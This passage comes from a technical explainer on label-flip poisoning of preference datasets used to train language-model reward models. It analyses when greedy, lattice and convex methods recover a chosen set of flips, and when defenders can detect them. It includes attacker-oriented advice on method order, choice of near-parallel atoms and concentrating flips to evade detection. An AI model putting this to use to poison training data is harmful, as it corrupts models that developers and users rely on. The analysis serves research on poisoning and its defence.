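The absolute value in step 1 can also make the search pick a flip that moves the gradient away from the target. If the third atom is reversed to (−0.707, −0.707), flipping label 3 moves the gradient directly away from the target, but the absolute correlation is still 1.41, so the search picks that flip and the residual grows from 1.41 to 2.41. Without the absolute value, the search would find flips 1 and 2. The proof above still works without the absolute value because the lower bound for true flips is positive.

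Wen's newer algorithm, binary least squares, picks the atom whose subtraction leaves the shortest residual. For atoms of equal length, this amounts to dropping the absolute value. In Wen's tests, it improved the probability of recovering the support by more than 25% over binary matching pursuit, with slightly more computation. It would still fail on the original example, because the wrong atom leaves the shortest residual there.

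### What unequal lengths cost

The published condition divides the permitted coherence by B/b. If the longest atom is three times as long as the shortest, two flips require μ < 1/9 instead of 1/3. But this penalty comes from the proof, and a small change removes it.

The proof bounds the correlation of every true flip, including the shortest. The search only needs one true flip to beat all the wrong atoms. So consider the longest true atom that remains, and call its length a. None of the other remaining atoms is longer than a, so its correlation is at least a − (k − 1)μa − ε, while a wrong atom's is at most kμa + ε. The true atom wins if a(1 − (2k − 1)μ) > 2ε. Since a is at least b, it is enough that

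$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K^*-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{b\,\big(1-(2K^*-1)\mu\big)}{2}.$$

Only the tolerance for error now depends on the atoms' lengths. With a single flip, $y = v_i$, the correlation of atom i is its full length, and that of any other atom is at most μ times that length. The search therefore succeeds whenever μ < 1, but the published condition requires μ < b/B.

The stricter condition also implies that every true flip has a larger correlation than every wrong atom in the first round, so one could take the K* largest correlations and skip the later rounds. Liu and Li prove this one-round result for atoms of length 1. When all atoms have equal length, the guarantee therefore covers only problems that a single ranking of the correlations can solve.

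Unequal lengths can even help. Suppose two true atoms have a cosine of −0.4 with each other, and a wrong atom has a cosine of 0.4 with both. If the true atoms have length 1, greedy search picks the wrong atom first, because it scores 0.8 and each true atom scores 0.6. If one true atom has length 3 instead, greedy search picks that atom first, with a score of 2.6 against 1.6 for the wrong atom. It then picks the other true atom, with a score of 1 against 0.4. This is Wen's observation about equal entries, with the lengths of the atoms in place of the sizes of the entries.

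### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the theorem on a synthetic dictionary of 200 atoms in 200 dimensions. They drew random directions repeatedly to keep the overlaps small and ended with μ ≈ 0.197, which is just under 1/5, so the guarantee covers three flips. They ran 200 trials for each number of flips from 1 to 60. In each trial, they chose the flips at random and ran the search for as many rounds as there were flips. The search found every flip in all trials with up to three flips. Beyond three, the share of true flips it found declined gradually.

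The experiment on real data used 20,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with features computed by DistilBERT, a small frozen language model. It compared two subsets of 401 pairs. One was random, and the other was built by adding a pair only if its atom overlapped little with those already in the subset. Each of the 200 trials per subset had ten true flips and a budget of 15.

| | Random subset | Low-coherence subset |
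|---|---|---|
| Mutual coherence | 0.807 | 0.263 |
| Flips the guarantee covers | 1 | 2 |
| Search for 10 flips | more wrong picks as the budget grows, and the residual can rise again | consistently more true flips found, with a residual often near zero after about 10 picks |

With the sharper argument, the figures of one and two flips follow from μ alone. The published theorem would also require the shortest atom to be at least 81% as long as the longest in the random subset, and at least 79% as long in the other.

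Ten flips is far more than the guarantee covers in either subset, so the theorem doesn't explain the good results on the second one. The experiment still shows that coherence matters in practice, since the subsets had the same size and came from the same data.

The setting was also easier than a real attack in two respects. First, Yang and colleagues built each target from planted flips, so an exact solution always existed. Second, there were at least as many equations as unknowns. DistilBERT's features have 768 dimensions, so the real-data problem has 768 equations for 401 labels, and the synthetic one has 200 for 200. In such cases, ordinary least squares recovers any number of planted flips exactly, unless some atoms are linear combinations of others. The experiments test the theorem's predictions, but they leave out the case sparse recovery is designed for, where the labels far outnumber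 the features.

### A ceiling for large datasets

In that case, μ can't be small. Bevelander, Batselier and Myers (2024), in *A divide-and-conquer approach for sparse recovery of high dimensional signals*, state the Welch bound, which limits the coherence of any n atoms in d dimensions:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}.$$

This follows from the n × n matrix of cosines between pairs of atoms, which has ones on its diagonal. The matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to n, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. This sum equals the sum of all the squared cosines in the matrix. The diagonal contributes n, so the other n(n − 1) entries have an average squared cosine of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest squared cosine among them is at least this average.

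The later defence paper by Yang and colleagues uses 160,000 training pairs with 384 features, for which the bound gives μ ≥ 0.051. The guarantee requires μ < 1/19 ≈ 0.053 for ten flips and μ < 1/21 ≈ 0.048 for eleven, so it can cover at most ten flips, or 0.006% of the labels, whatever the features are. A sharper classical bound, which uses fourth powers of the cosines as well as squares, gives μ ≥ 0.073 and lowers the maximum to seven. The same paper uses binary matching pursuit to choose 48,000 flips. The search can still be a good heuristic at that scale, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it finds the right flips.

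Adding features would only slowly increase the number of flips the guarantee covers. The smallest successful flip attack on a language-model reward described earlier changed 0.3% of the labels, which is 480 flips in a dataset of 160,000 pairs. By the Welch bound, a guarantee for 480 flips would need at least 136,000 features.

Real data will usually fall short of the ceiling. Coherence is a maximum over pairs of atoms, so adding data can only raise it. One common situation is enough to spoil the guarantee. Suppose annotators compare three answers to the same prompt and prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Up to the factor β, the three atoms are

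$$\psi_A - \psi_B, \qquad \psi_B - \psi_C, \qquad \psi_A - \psi_C,$$

where ψ stands for the features of each answer. The first two add up to the third, as in the earlier example of three atoms in a plane, so no method can tell flips of the first two labels from a flip of the third. The atoms are also the sides of a triangle. Every triangle has an angle of 60 degrees or less, so μ is at least 0.5 and the guarantee covers one flip at most.

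The condition on the error is just as restrictive when the attacker chooses the target freely. The theorem never allows an error longer than half the shortest atom. With 160,000 atoms there are about 3 × 10⁴⁵ ways to choose ten flips, but the resulting sums are still very sparse in 384 dimensions. Suppose all atoms have length 1, and consider the targets of length up to √10 ≈ 3.2, the length of a sum of ten atoms at right angles. By volume, less than one part in 10²⁶⁰ of these targets lies within 0.5 of any ten-flip sum. A target chosen without regard to the atoms will therefore almost never meet the theorem's assumptions.

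### Why other guarantees are more generous

A guarantee based on coherence is conservative because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all add up with the same sign. In the synthetic experiment with ten flips, this gives a bound of 10 × 0.197 = 1.97 on a wrong atom's correlation. But two random directions in 200 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.07 in magnitude, and overlaps with random signs partly cancel. Ten of them typically add up to about 0.07 × √10 ≈ 0.22, compared with about 1 for a true atom. This explains why the search kept working beyond three flips.

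The restricted isometry property takes account of such cancellation by looking at groups of atoms together. For atoms of length 1, the constant $\delta_k$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_k)\|x\|^2 \le \|Vx\|^2 \le (1+\delta_k)\|x\|^2$$

holds for every x with at most k nonzero entries. If $\delta_k$ is small, every group of k atoms behaves almost as if the atoms were at right angles. Matrices with independent random entries have this property with high probability, for k up to roughly d divided by a logarithm. Coherence guarantees stop at around √d/2. Karahanoglu and Erdogan describe algorithms that turn the property into strong recovery guarantees by selecting several atoms per round and then discarding the weakest.

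Picking one atom at a time benefits less. Liu and Li prove that their whole-atom search succeeds without error if

$$\delta_{K^*+1} < \frac{1}{\sqrt{K^*+1}},$$

and this limit itself shrinks as the number of flips grows.

These results also require assumptions that are hard to justify for preference data. Anyone can compute μ by comparing all pairs of atoms, but Rekha and colleagues note that checking the restricted isometry property of a given matrix is NP-hard. Still, one can sometimes show that the required condition fails. For atoms of length 1, $\delta_2$ equals μ. In the random subset of 401 pairs, it would be 0.807, above the limit of 0.707 that Liu and Li's condition sets for even a single flip. If annotators compared three answers with each other, $\delta_3$ is at least 1, because the three resulting atoms can be combined to give zero. The condition then fails for two or more flips,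 regardless of the rest of the data.

Average-case guarantees do not cover every possible support. According to Karahanoglu and Erdogan, the guarantees for orthogonal matching pursuit with random matrices hold with high probability for each fixed sparse vector, but not for all of them at once. *Recovery of Binary Sparse Signals with Biased Measurement Matrices* (2018) describes similar estimates of how many random Gaussian measurements a convex method needs to recover vectors of zeros and ones.

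In both cases the dictionary is random and independent of the support. In a flip attack, the dictionary comes from real prompts and answers, and the attacker chooses the flips after seeing it, so the support depends on the dictionary. Ten atoms of length 1 at right angles to each other can cancel a gradient of length 3.2, while ten that point the same way can cancel one of length 10. An attacker with a small budget therefore wants atoms that point in nearly the same direction, which are the hardest to tell apart.

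## Can lattice or convex methods recover flips that greedy search misses?

Lattice and convex methods can both recover flips that greedy search misses, because they consider all the labels together instead of choosing them one at a time. Lattice methods search over integer coefficients, and convex methods allow fractional flips. Each solves some problems that the other fails on, and neither has a guarantee that covers a large preference dataset.

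### Searching over whole numbers

The lattice method of Yang and colleagues starts from the closest vector problem, which is to find the lattice point nearest to the target y = −g†. The lattice is the grid of all integer combinations Vz of the atoms.

Restricting coefficients to whole numbers still allows solutions that don't correspond to any set of flips. Suppose there is one feature, the atoms are 3 and 2, and the target is 5. Flipping both labels reaches the target, but so do coefficients of 3 and −2, since 9 − 4 = 5, and the search could return either solution. The second is invalid because each label can only be flipped once or not at all. Clipping its coefficients to the range from 0 to 1 leaves only the first flip, which misses the target by 2.

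Yang and colleagues therefore extend each atom with a block of n extra entries, all zero except for a penalty M > 0 in the atom's own position. The target gets zeros in the whole block. The squared distance to the target is then

$$F_M(z) = \|Vz - y\|^2 + M^2\sum_i z_i^2.$$

In the example, the penalty is 2M² for flipping both labels and 13M² for the impossible answer. For a vector of zeros and ones, the sum of squares is the number of flips, so the penalty is also lower for attacks with fewer flips.

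Minimizing F_M exactly is hard, so the method approximates the minimum with two algorithms. LLL reduction (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982) replaces the vectors that generate the lattice, called its basis, with shorter ones that are closer to perpendicular. It subtracts whole multiples of earlier vectors from later ones and swaps neighbours that are in a bad order. For example, subtracting 4 times (1,0) from (4,1) gives (0,1), and the new pair generates the same lattice. Babai's nearest-plane algorithm (1986) then divides the lattice into parallel planes and chooses the one nearest the target, which fixes one coefficient. It repeats this step inside the chosen plane until every coefficient is fixed. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) illustrates how a shorter, more orthogonal basis can improve the result. Finally, the method clips any coefficient outside the range from 0 to 1.

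This approach can solve the problem that greedy search failed on, with atoms (1,0), (0,1) and (0.707, 0.707) and target (1,1). F_M is 2M² for the two true flips and M² plus a squared residual of 0.17 for flipping the third label alone. The true flips therefore minimize F_M whenever M is below 0.41.

### Two guarantees that cannot hold together

Yang and colleagues prove one guarantee for large M and another for small M. Let B be the length of the longest atom and R the residual that the true flips leave. The first guarantee says that every coefficient of the minimizer is −1, 0 or 1 if M is at least

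$$M_0 = \frac{B\sqrt{K^*} + \sqrt{B^2K^* + 6BR + 3B^2}}{3}.$$

If a coefficient had absolute value 2 or more, moving it toward zero by 1 would lower the penalty by at least 3M², which is more than the fit could worsen. Ruling out negative coefficients as well leaves only zeros and ones.

The second guarantee applies when the true flips reach the target exactly, and it covers only comparisons between vectors of zeros and ones. For every k < K*, it requires the best attack with k flips to leave a squared residual greater than M²(K* − k). Using fewer than K* flips then increases the squared residual by more than it reduces the penalty, so the minimizer reaches the target with the fewest possible flips.

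Yang and colleagues computed both thresholds for two test problems and tried 25 values of M on each.

| | Synthetic atoms | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and dimensions | 20 labels, 64 dimensions | 50 labels, 768 dimensions |
| True flips | 5 | 7 |
| M₀, above which coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 | 1.69 | 6.72 |
| Limit below which separation holds | 0.68 | 1.32 |

On both problems, the method found nearly all the true flips when M was below the separation limit, but its success fell quickly as M rose above that limit.

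The gap between the thresholds isn't an accident of these datasets. In the exact case, no value of M can satisfy both conditions. Remove one flip from the true attack, and the residual is the removed atom, whose length is at most B. Separation at k = K* − 1 therefore requires M < B. But with R = 0,

$$M_0 = \frac{B\big(\sqrt{K^*} + \sqrt{K^*+3}\big)}{3},$$

which equals B for one flip and grows with every further flip.

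The first guarantee applies only where the answer is wrong. When M exceeds B, dropping any flip from an exact attack lowers the penalty by M² and raises the squared residual by less than M². With two or more true flips, M₀ is greater than B, so the minimizer never reaches the target when M is at least M₀.

No single M works for every dataset. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample in which one atom of length M/2 equals the target. One flip solves the problem with an objective value of M², but flipping nothing gives a lower value, M²/4. M has to be small compared with the atoms, and finding the exact separation limit means checking every smaller attack. That was possible with 50 labels, but for ten flips among 401 labels, there are about 7 × 10¹⁷ sets of nine flips alone to check.

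### Why small penalties work anyway

The first condition is stricter than necessary, so the conflict between the theorems doesn't show that the method fails. In the exact case, the true flips give an objective value of M²K*. The minimizer's value can't be higher, so its squared coefficients add up to at most K*. A coefficient of 2 would add 4 to that sum, so with three flips or fewer, every coefficient must be −1, 0 or 1, whatever M is.

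Only finitely many whole-number vectors meet this limit, so those that miss the target miss it by at least some fixed distance. If M is small enough, any miss adds more to the objective than the whole penalty on the true flips. The minimizer is then the exact solution with the smallest sum of squares. This is the true attack unless another exact solution has an equal or smaller sum of squares.

Preference data can contain such a solution. Suppose annotators compare five answers to one prompt and prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, A to E, and D to E. The attacker flips the first three labels, and the target is

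$$(\psi_A-\psi_B)+(\psi_B-\psi_C)+(\psi_C-\psi_D) = \psi_A-\psi_D.$$

Adding the atom for A and E and subtracting the atom for D and E gives the same vector. The squared coefficients of this solution sum to 2, compared with 3 for the true flips, so a perfect lattice search never returns the true flips, whatever M is. If it returns the shorter solution, clipping turns the −1 into 0 and leaves a single wrong flip. Requiring nonnegative coefficients would prevent this, but the published algorithm doesn't do so during the search.

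LLL and Babai's algorithm may also miss the minimizer. The worst-case bound that Yang and colleagues cite, with the setting used in the experiments, allows an answer $\sqrt n \cdot 2^{n/2}$ times as far from the target as the nearest lattice point. For 50 labels, that factor is about 240 million. No efficient algorithm is likely to come close to the best answer on every lattice, because even approximating the closest vector to within a factor of $n^{c/\log\log n}$ is NP-hard for some constant c > 0, according to *On the Closest Vector Problem with a Distance Guarantee* (2014).

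A stronger guarantee holds in an easy special case. *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (2024) analyses a simpler algorithm, also by Babai, that rounds all the coefficients at once. It succeeds if the error is less than half the smallest singular value of the basis, which is the least length to which the basis can map a vector of length 1. Let s be that value for V. In the penalized problem, the true flips miss the extended target by M√K*, and the smallest singular value is $\sqrt{s^2+M^2}$. Rounding therefore finds the true flips if

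$$M < \frac{s}{\sqrt{4K^*-1}}.$$

The same condition is enough for the nearest-plane algorithm, which needs the error to be less than half the smallest spacing between its planes. That spacing is always at least the smallest singular value, and LLL never makes it smaller.

If the atoms are linearly independent, s is positive and a small enough M always satisfies the condition. But ordinary least squares is then enough, as in the greedy experiments. Both lattice tests had far fewer labels than dimensions, so their atoms were probably linearly independent. With more labels than features, s is zero and the condition cannot hold.

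### A lattice guarantee that depends on precision

Even with more labels than features, lattice methods can guarantee recovery of any set of flips if the numbers have enough digits. For example, with one feature and the atoms 1, 10 and 100, a total of 101 means the attacker flipped the first and third labels. All three atoms point the same way, so their coherence is 1 and they tie in greedy search.

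Random atoms can work the same way. *High Dimensional Linear Regression using Lattice Basis Reduction* (Gamarnik and Zadik, 2018) proves that an efficient LLL-based algorithm recovers vectors of zeros and ones from a single equation, with probability approaching 1 as the number of unknowns grows. The algorithm multiplies the equation by a very large number before reducing the lattice, which plays the same role as a tiny M. The usual convex methods fail with so few equations. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) extends the result to other kinds of unknown vector, again for random data.

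For n labels and one equation, lattice recovery requires an error below roughly $2^{-n^2/2}$. With 50 labels, that is $2^{-1250}$, which is smaller than any positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent. More equations loosen this requirement, but for 160,000 labels and 384 features the formula still requires about 34 million binary digits, while features stored in 32-bit arithmetic have about 24 significant binary digits. The atoms would also have to be random, which is not true of preference data.

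### Allowing fractions of a flip

The convex method lets each $x_i$ take any value from 0 to 1 and looks for the smallest total:

$$\min \sum_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad Vx = y,\quad 0 \le x_i \le 1.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. In signal processing, it is called basis pursuit with box constraints.

The convex method recovers the true flips in the five-answer example if the answers' features are linearly independent. The contributions of E must then cancel. Both atoms that involve E subtract $\psi_E$, and neither can have a negative coefficient, so both coefficients are zero and only the true flips remain. Greedy search can fail on the same example. Suppose the features have length 1 and are orthogonal, except that D and E have a cosine of 0.5. The atom for A and E then has a correlation of 1.06 with the target, and no true atom exceeds 0.71,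 so greedy search picks a wrong flip first.

The convex method fails when the atoms are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.707, 0.707) and the true attack flips the first two. It gives each true flip a weight of 0.29 and the wrong flip a weight of 1, because their total of 1.59 is less than the true attack's total of 2.

The convex method works exactly when the binary null space property holds. Let S be the set of true flips. Any other solution differs from the true one by a nonzero vector w with Vw = 0. Since the true entries are 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, the entries of w must be at most 0 on S and at least 0 elsewhere. The property requires the entries of every such w to have a positive sum.

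If the property holds, every other solution has a larger total, so the true flips are the unique answer. If it fails, some w has a sum of zero or less. Adding a small multiple of w to the true vector gives another vector that stays inside the box, satisfies the equations and has no larger total, so the true flips aren't the unique answer. In the failed example, w = (−0.707, −0.707, 1) has the right signs and a sum of −0.41. Stojnic introduced the property as a sufficient condition, and Keiper, Kutyniok and colleagues (2016) prove in *Compressed Sensing for Finite-Valued Signals* that it is also necessary.

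The property concerns one set of flips, but a guarantee against an attacker has to cover many. Keiper and colleagues show that covering many sets removes much of the advantage. If the method has to recover every subset of S, the upper limit $x_i \le 1$ no longer helps, because the condition is the same as for arbitrary nonnegative values.

### How many equations the convex method needs

For random atoms, the box alone can determine the answer once there are about half as many equations as labels, however many labels the attacker flips. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) gives the exact probability that only one point in the box satisfies the equations. For n labels and d equations, it equals the probability of getting at least n − d heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. With 50 labels, the probability is 50% for 25 equations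 and 99.8% for 35.

Minimizing the total reduces the number of equations needed when flips are rare. Keiper and colleagues give a formula, for Gaussian atoms and a fixed set of flips, for the number of equations at which recovery switches from failing to succeeding. The formula gives about 16 equations for 7 flips among 50 labels, and about 41 for 10 flips among 401.

For the 160,000 labels and 384 features in the defence paper by Yang and colleagues, the switch from recovery to failure would come at about 36 flips if the atoms were Gaussian. This is an estimate, not a guarantee, because the theorem adds a safety margin that alone exceeds 384 equations. Recovering that paper's 48,000 flips would take more than 70,000 features.

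Flips may be easier to recover when the atoms share a common direction. *Recovery of Binary Sparse Signals with Biased Measurement Matrices* proves that if all entries of a random matrix have the same positive average, the number of equations needed is proportional to min(k, n − k) log n, where k is the number of ones. The shared average roughly reveals how many entries are 1, so least squares inside the box gives the same answer without minimizing the total. Preference atoms may have some bias of this kind, since each points from the rejected answer toward the preferred one. But the theorem requires independent random entries, so it doesn't apply directly.

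The convex method can also recover the flips when Vx only approximately equals y. Keiper and colleagues replace Vx = y with $\|Vx-y\| \le \eta$ and prove, under a stronger version of the null space property, that the total error in x is at most a constant times η. If that error is below ½, rounding x gives the exact flips. The constant depends on the dictionary and is hard to compute for real data.

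### Choosing between the three methods

Yang and colleagues ran the lattice method and greedy search on the same 50 preference pairs but did not test the convex method. The lattice method found the same seven flips as greedy search and took about 5,000 times as long.

| | Greedy | Lattice | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for exact recovery | low coherence | none that covers the full algorithm when labels outnumber features, except for random data with extreme precision | binary null space property |
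| Can one check the condition? | yes, by comparing all pairs of atoms | separation only for small problems | hard for all possible attacks at once |
| Main cost | one inner product per atom and round | LLL reduction of n vectors with d + n entries each | one linear program with n unknowns |
| Time on the shared problem | 0.00014 s | 0.69 s | not tested |
| Scale reached on preference data | 48,000 flips among 160,000 labels, without a recovery guarantee | 7 flips among 50 labels | no direct test |

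The lattice method is only practical for small problems. For 160,000 labels and 384 features, its starting basis would have about 26 billion entries, and reducing it would take far more work than storing it. Linear programs scale better. Kusaka and colleagues used them to shrink existing attacks on much larger preference datasets, but did not try to recover a hidden set of flips.

An attacker can use any of these methods without a guarantee, because they can check a proposed set of flips by adding up its atoms and comparing the sum with the target. A reasonable approach is therefore to try greedy search first, then the linear program, and then, if the problem is small, the lattice method with several values of M. The check confirms that the flips reach the target, but it doesn't rule out a smaller set that also reaches it.

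## Can a defender who sees only the corrupted data identify the flips?

A defender can identify the flips if honest labels follow a simple pattern almost exactly and the flips are spread out. Preference labels usually don't follow such a pattern because honest annotators often disagree, and an attacker can choose flips that aren't spread out. The recovery guarantees for preference flips also require a target vector y, which the attacker knows and the defender doesn't. Regression methods don't need this vector because they check the labels against each other.

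### The missing measurement

Suppose the defender knew θ*, the parameters that training on the clean labels would have reached. The clean gradient is zero at θ*, so the gradient on the corrupted data is Vx, the sum of the true flips' atoms. The defender has to compute atoms from the observed labels, which reverses the sign of every flipped label's atom. This only changes the sign of the sum, so the defender could run the same greedy search as the attacker, with the same guarantee.

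A trusted sample of clean labels gives only an approximation, θ₀. The observed gradient is then Vx + e, where e is the clean gradient at θ₀. The recovery theorem of Yang and colleagues requires e to be shorter than half the length of the shortest atom.

Honest disagreement alone makes e longer than that. An example's gradient is its atom, reversed, times the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. Suppose all atoms have length 1 and annotators pick the likelier answer 90% of the time. At the true parameters, nine labels in ten contribute a vector of length 0.1, and the tenth contributes one of length 0.9 in the opposite direction. These average out to zero, but their root-mean-square length is

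$$\sqrt{0.9 \cdot 0.1^2 + 0.1 \cdot 0.9^2} = 0.3,$$

so the sum over n examples typically has length 0.3√n. Estimating the parameters from n₀ separate trusted examples adds more error. To first order, the total is $0.3\,n\sqrt{1/n + 1/n_0}$.

| Trusted examples | Error with 401 pairs | Error with 160,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 1,523 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 495 |
| unlimited | 6.0 | 120 |

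The theorem's limit is 0.5. Checking labels inside the dataset doesn't solve the problem either, because every unchecked label adds noise. The defender would have to check all but about two labels, which leaves almost nothing to identify.

The limit of 0.5 allows for an error in the worst possible direction. With the large dataset, the error is too big even in a more typical direction. An error of length 120, spread evenly over 384 dimensions, has a component of about 6 along a typical atom, while a true flip contributes 1.

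A defender who has θ₀ could instead check each label separately and flag those that are unlikely under the model, but most of the flagged labels would be honest. Among 160,000 pairs, about 16,000 honest labels go against the likelier answer. If an attacker flips 480 labels that matched the likelier answer, the flips make up less than 3% of the labels that look wrong.

### Using the labels to check each other

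When labels are numbers that follow the features closely, the honest examples can serve as the reference. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, use the mean-shift model

$$y = Xw + \gamma + \varepsilon.$$

Here y holds the n labels, X holds p features for each example, w holds the regression coefficients and ε is ordinary noise. The vector γ gives each example its own correction, which is nonzero only where the label is wrong. Setting γ = y and w = 0 would fit any data perfectly, so the method looks for a sparse γ.

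The unknown w drops out after one step. The hat matrix $H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ turns the labels into the fitted values of ordinary least squares, so I − H turns them into residuals. Since (I − H)X = 0,

$$(I-H)\,y = (I-H)\,\gamma + (I-H)\,\varepsilon.$$

This is a sparse recovery problem with I − H as the dictionary. It has n − p independent equations for n unknowns. With 160,000 labels and 384 features, that is 159,616 equations, compared with 384 in the gradient problem.

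Without noise, the labels determine every set of at most K corrections if any two different regression models disagree on more than 2K examples. Suppose models w and w′, with corrections γ and γ′, fit the same labels. Then Xw + γ = Xw′ + γ′, so X(w − w′) = γ′ − γ. If γ and γ′ each contain at most K corrections, the right-hand side has at most 2K nonzero entries, so the models disagree on at most 2K examples and must be the same. If two different models do disagree on 2K or fewer examples, an attacker can change the labels on half of those examples. Both models then need equally many corrections, and the defender can't tell which is correct.

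Coherence gives a condition that is easier to check. The inner product of columns i and j of I − H is −h_ij, the negative of an entry of H, and the squared length of column i is 1 − h_i, where h_i is the i-th diagonal entry. So

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} \frac{|h_{ij}|}{\sqrt{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)}}.$$

The labels don't appear in this formula, so the defender can compute μ exactly from corrupted data.

The simplest case is a regression with only an intercept, where all honest labels equal the same unknown number. Every entry of H is 1/n, so μ = 1/(n − 1), and the uniqueness condition μ < 1/(2K − 1) becomes K < n/2. This matches the breakdown point of the median, the share of bad data it can withstand, because the number w that minimizes the total absolute correction is the median. With the labels 3, 3, 3, 9 and 10, the mean is 5.6 and every label looks wrong, but the median is 3 and only the last two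 need corrections.

With more features, the guarantee covers a smaller share of the labels. For 160,000 examples and 384 features, the Welch bound gives μ ≥ 0.00012, so a coherence guarantee can cover at most 4,078 corrections, or 2.5% of the labels. With independent Gaussian features, it would cover roughly 600. Both are far above the ceiling of ten in the gradient problem.

Recovery can be much harder on real data. Suppose m examples share a feature that no other example has, such as a rare topic with its own average. Those m examples then form a small intercept-only problem, so the guarantee for the whole dataset requires K < m/2. With m = 3, the guarantee covers one flip. With m = 2, the two labels may disagree, but nothing shows which is wrong. With m = 1, the regression fits the wrong label.

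Random errors are much easier to identify than chosen ones because an attacker can concentrate flips where they outnumber the unflipped labels. Suppose 160,000 examples are divided into 1,000 groups of 160, each with its own average. If 480 errors fall at random, a typical group gets none or one, and most labels in every group are unflipped. An attacker with 480 flips can instead corrupt 81 labels in each of five groups. The explanation that requires the fewest corrections then treats the 79 unflipped labels in each of those groups as the errors, because a different model now fits those groups better than the true one.

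### Finding the corrections

Searching all sparse vectors γ is too slow, so the usual method adds a penalty on the total size of the corrections, called an ℓ1 penalty:

$$\min_{w,\gamma}\ \tfrac12\|y - Xw - \gamma\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i|\gamma_i|.$$

She and Owen solve this by alternating two steps. They fit w by least squares to the corrected labels y − γ, then set each γ_i to the residual of example i, shrunk toward zero by λ. If the residual is smaller than λ in magnitude, γ_i is zero. The resulting w is the same as in Huber's robust regression, which penalizes large residuals linearly instead of quadratically.

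Whether an ℓ1 penalty finds the right support depends on the irrepresentable condition. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, describe it for the lasso, which is least squares with an ℓ1 penalty. Let A be the dictionary, S the true support and $A_S$ the columns in S. The condition is

$$\big|a_i^\top A_S(A_S^\top A_S)^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\gamma_S)\big| < 1 \quad\text{for every } i \notin S.$$

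The lasso requires, roughly, that no clean column resemble a combination of the corrupted columns too closely. If this condition fails, no choice of λ makes the lasso reliably find the right support and signs, however much data there is.

For the dictionary I − H, the condition has a useful interpretation. Write $G = X_{\text{clean}}^\top X_{\text{clean}}$ for the clean examples alone. A standard matrix identity turns the condition into

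$$\Big|\sum_{j \in S}\operatorname{sign}(\gamma_j)\,x_j^\top G^{-1}x_i\Big| < 1 \quad\text{for every clean } i.$$

The number $x_j^\top G^{-1}x_i$ is the weight of label i when a regression on clean data predicts label j. So no clean label may have too much of the total weight in the predictions for the corrupted examples. In the intercept-only case, each weight is 1/(n − K). If all the errors have the same sign, the condition is K/(n − K) < 1, which again means K < n/2.

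The condition fails on a well-known artificial dataset of 75 examples by Hawkins, Bradu and Kass. The first ten examples are outliers, each with a true correction of 10. The next four are uncorrupted but lie in the same remote region of the feature space. A regression fitted to the uncorrupted examples would predict each outlier from those four, with a weight of roughly a quarter on each. The sum over the ten outliers is therefore about 10/4 = 2.5, and the condition requires it to be less than 1. When She and Owen ran the ℓ1 method, it gave the four uncorrupted examples corrections between −7.6 and −9.7 and gave the ten outliers none. Changing λ didn't fix this.

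Statisticians call h_i the leverage of example i. Points like these have high leverage, meaning they pull the fitted model toward their own labels. A label error of size 2 at a point with leverage 0.99 leaves a residual of only 0.02 there. In a K-flip attack, the features stay fixed, so the attacker can't create new high-leverage points but can flip the labels of existing ones.

She and Owen's remedy is hard thresholding, which keeps a large residual at its full size instead of shrinking it. On the same dataset, this found exactly the ten outliers, with corrections between 9.7 and 10.8. However, hard thresholding makes the problem nonconvex, so the answer can depend on the starting point. According to the review *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), these methods resist high-leverage outliers if they start from an estimate that already tolerates many outliers. She and Owen note that the time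 needed to compute such estimates typically grows exponentially with the number of features, and that most published examples have ten features or fewer.

When there are at least as many features as examples, I − H can be zero, which leaves no equations. Justice pursuit deals with this by assuming that w is also sparse and minimizing $\|w\|_1 + \lambda\|\gamma\|_1$ subject to y = Xw + γ. Descloux, Boyer and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lasso-Zero for sparse corruption and model selection with missing covariates*, study a version that then sets small entries to zero. They prove that it can recover the signs of both w and γ only if the true pair is the unique solution of the noiseless problem, and that this condition is also sufficient when the nonzero entries are large enough. For random Gaussian features, they show that the method can find the support of w despite errors in a fixed fraction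 of the labels, but this result does not guarantee that it can identify which labels are wrong. Their full method, Robust Lasso-Zero, repeats the calculation with random noise columns added to the dictionary and takes the median of the results.

The requirement of large entries is a problem for flips, because a flip between −1 and +1 always changes the label by 2. In ordinary regression, by contrast, an outlier can be more extreme, which makes it easier to find.

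Clean data from a related problem can replace the honest majority. *Robust transfer regression with corrupted labels* (Pan, 2025) first estimates w from clean source data, then uses the corrupted data to estimate two sparse vectors, one for the difference between the two problems and one for the label errors. The bound on the coefficient error has three parts, which come from the source data, the difference between the problems and the label errors. In simulations of signal reconstruction, the method still worked with more than half of the labels corrupted. But the theory requires the number of wrong labels times log n to become negligible compared with n, so the corrupted share must shrink toward zero as the dataset grows.

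### An exact recovery theorem for classifiers

*Knockoffs-SPR* (Wang, Fu and Sun, 2023) applies the mean-shift model to image classifiers. With C classes, each label becomes a vector of C numbers, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and X holds features from a neural network. The paper's basic method, SPR (scalable penalized regression), projects out X and gradually lowers λ from a very large value. SPR treats examples whose corrections become nonzero earlier as more suspicious, and by default it keeps the less suspicious half of the data.

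The recovery theorem treats all nC label entries as one long vector. Let A be the dictionary with a copy of I − H for each class, S the set of wrong entries, σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and a the largest squared length of a clean column, which is at most 1. The theorem has three conditions:

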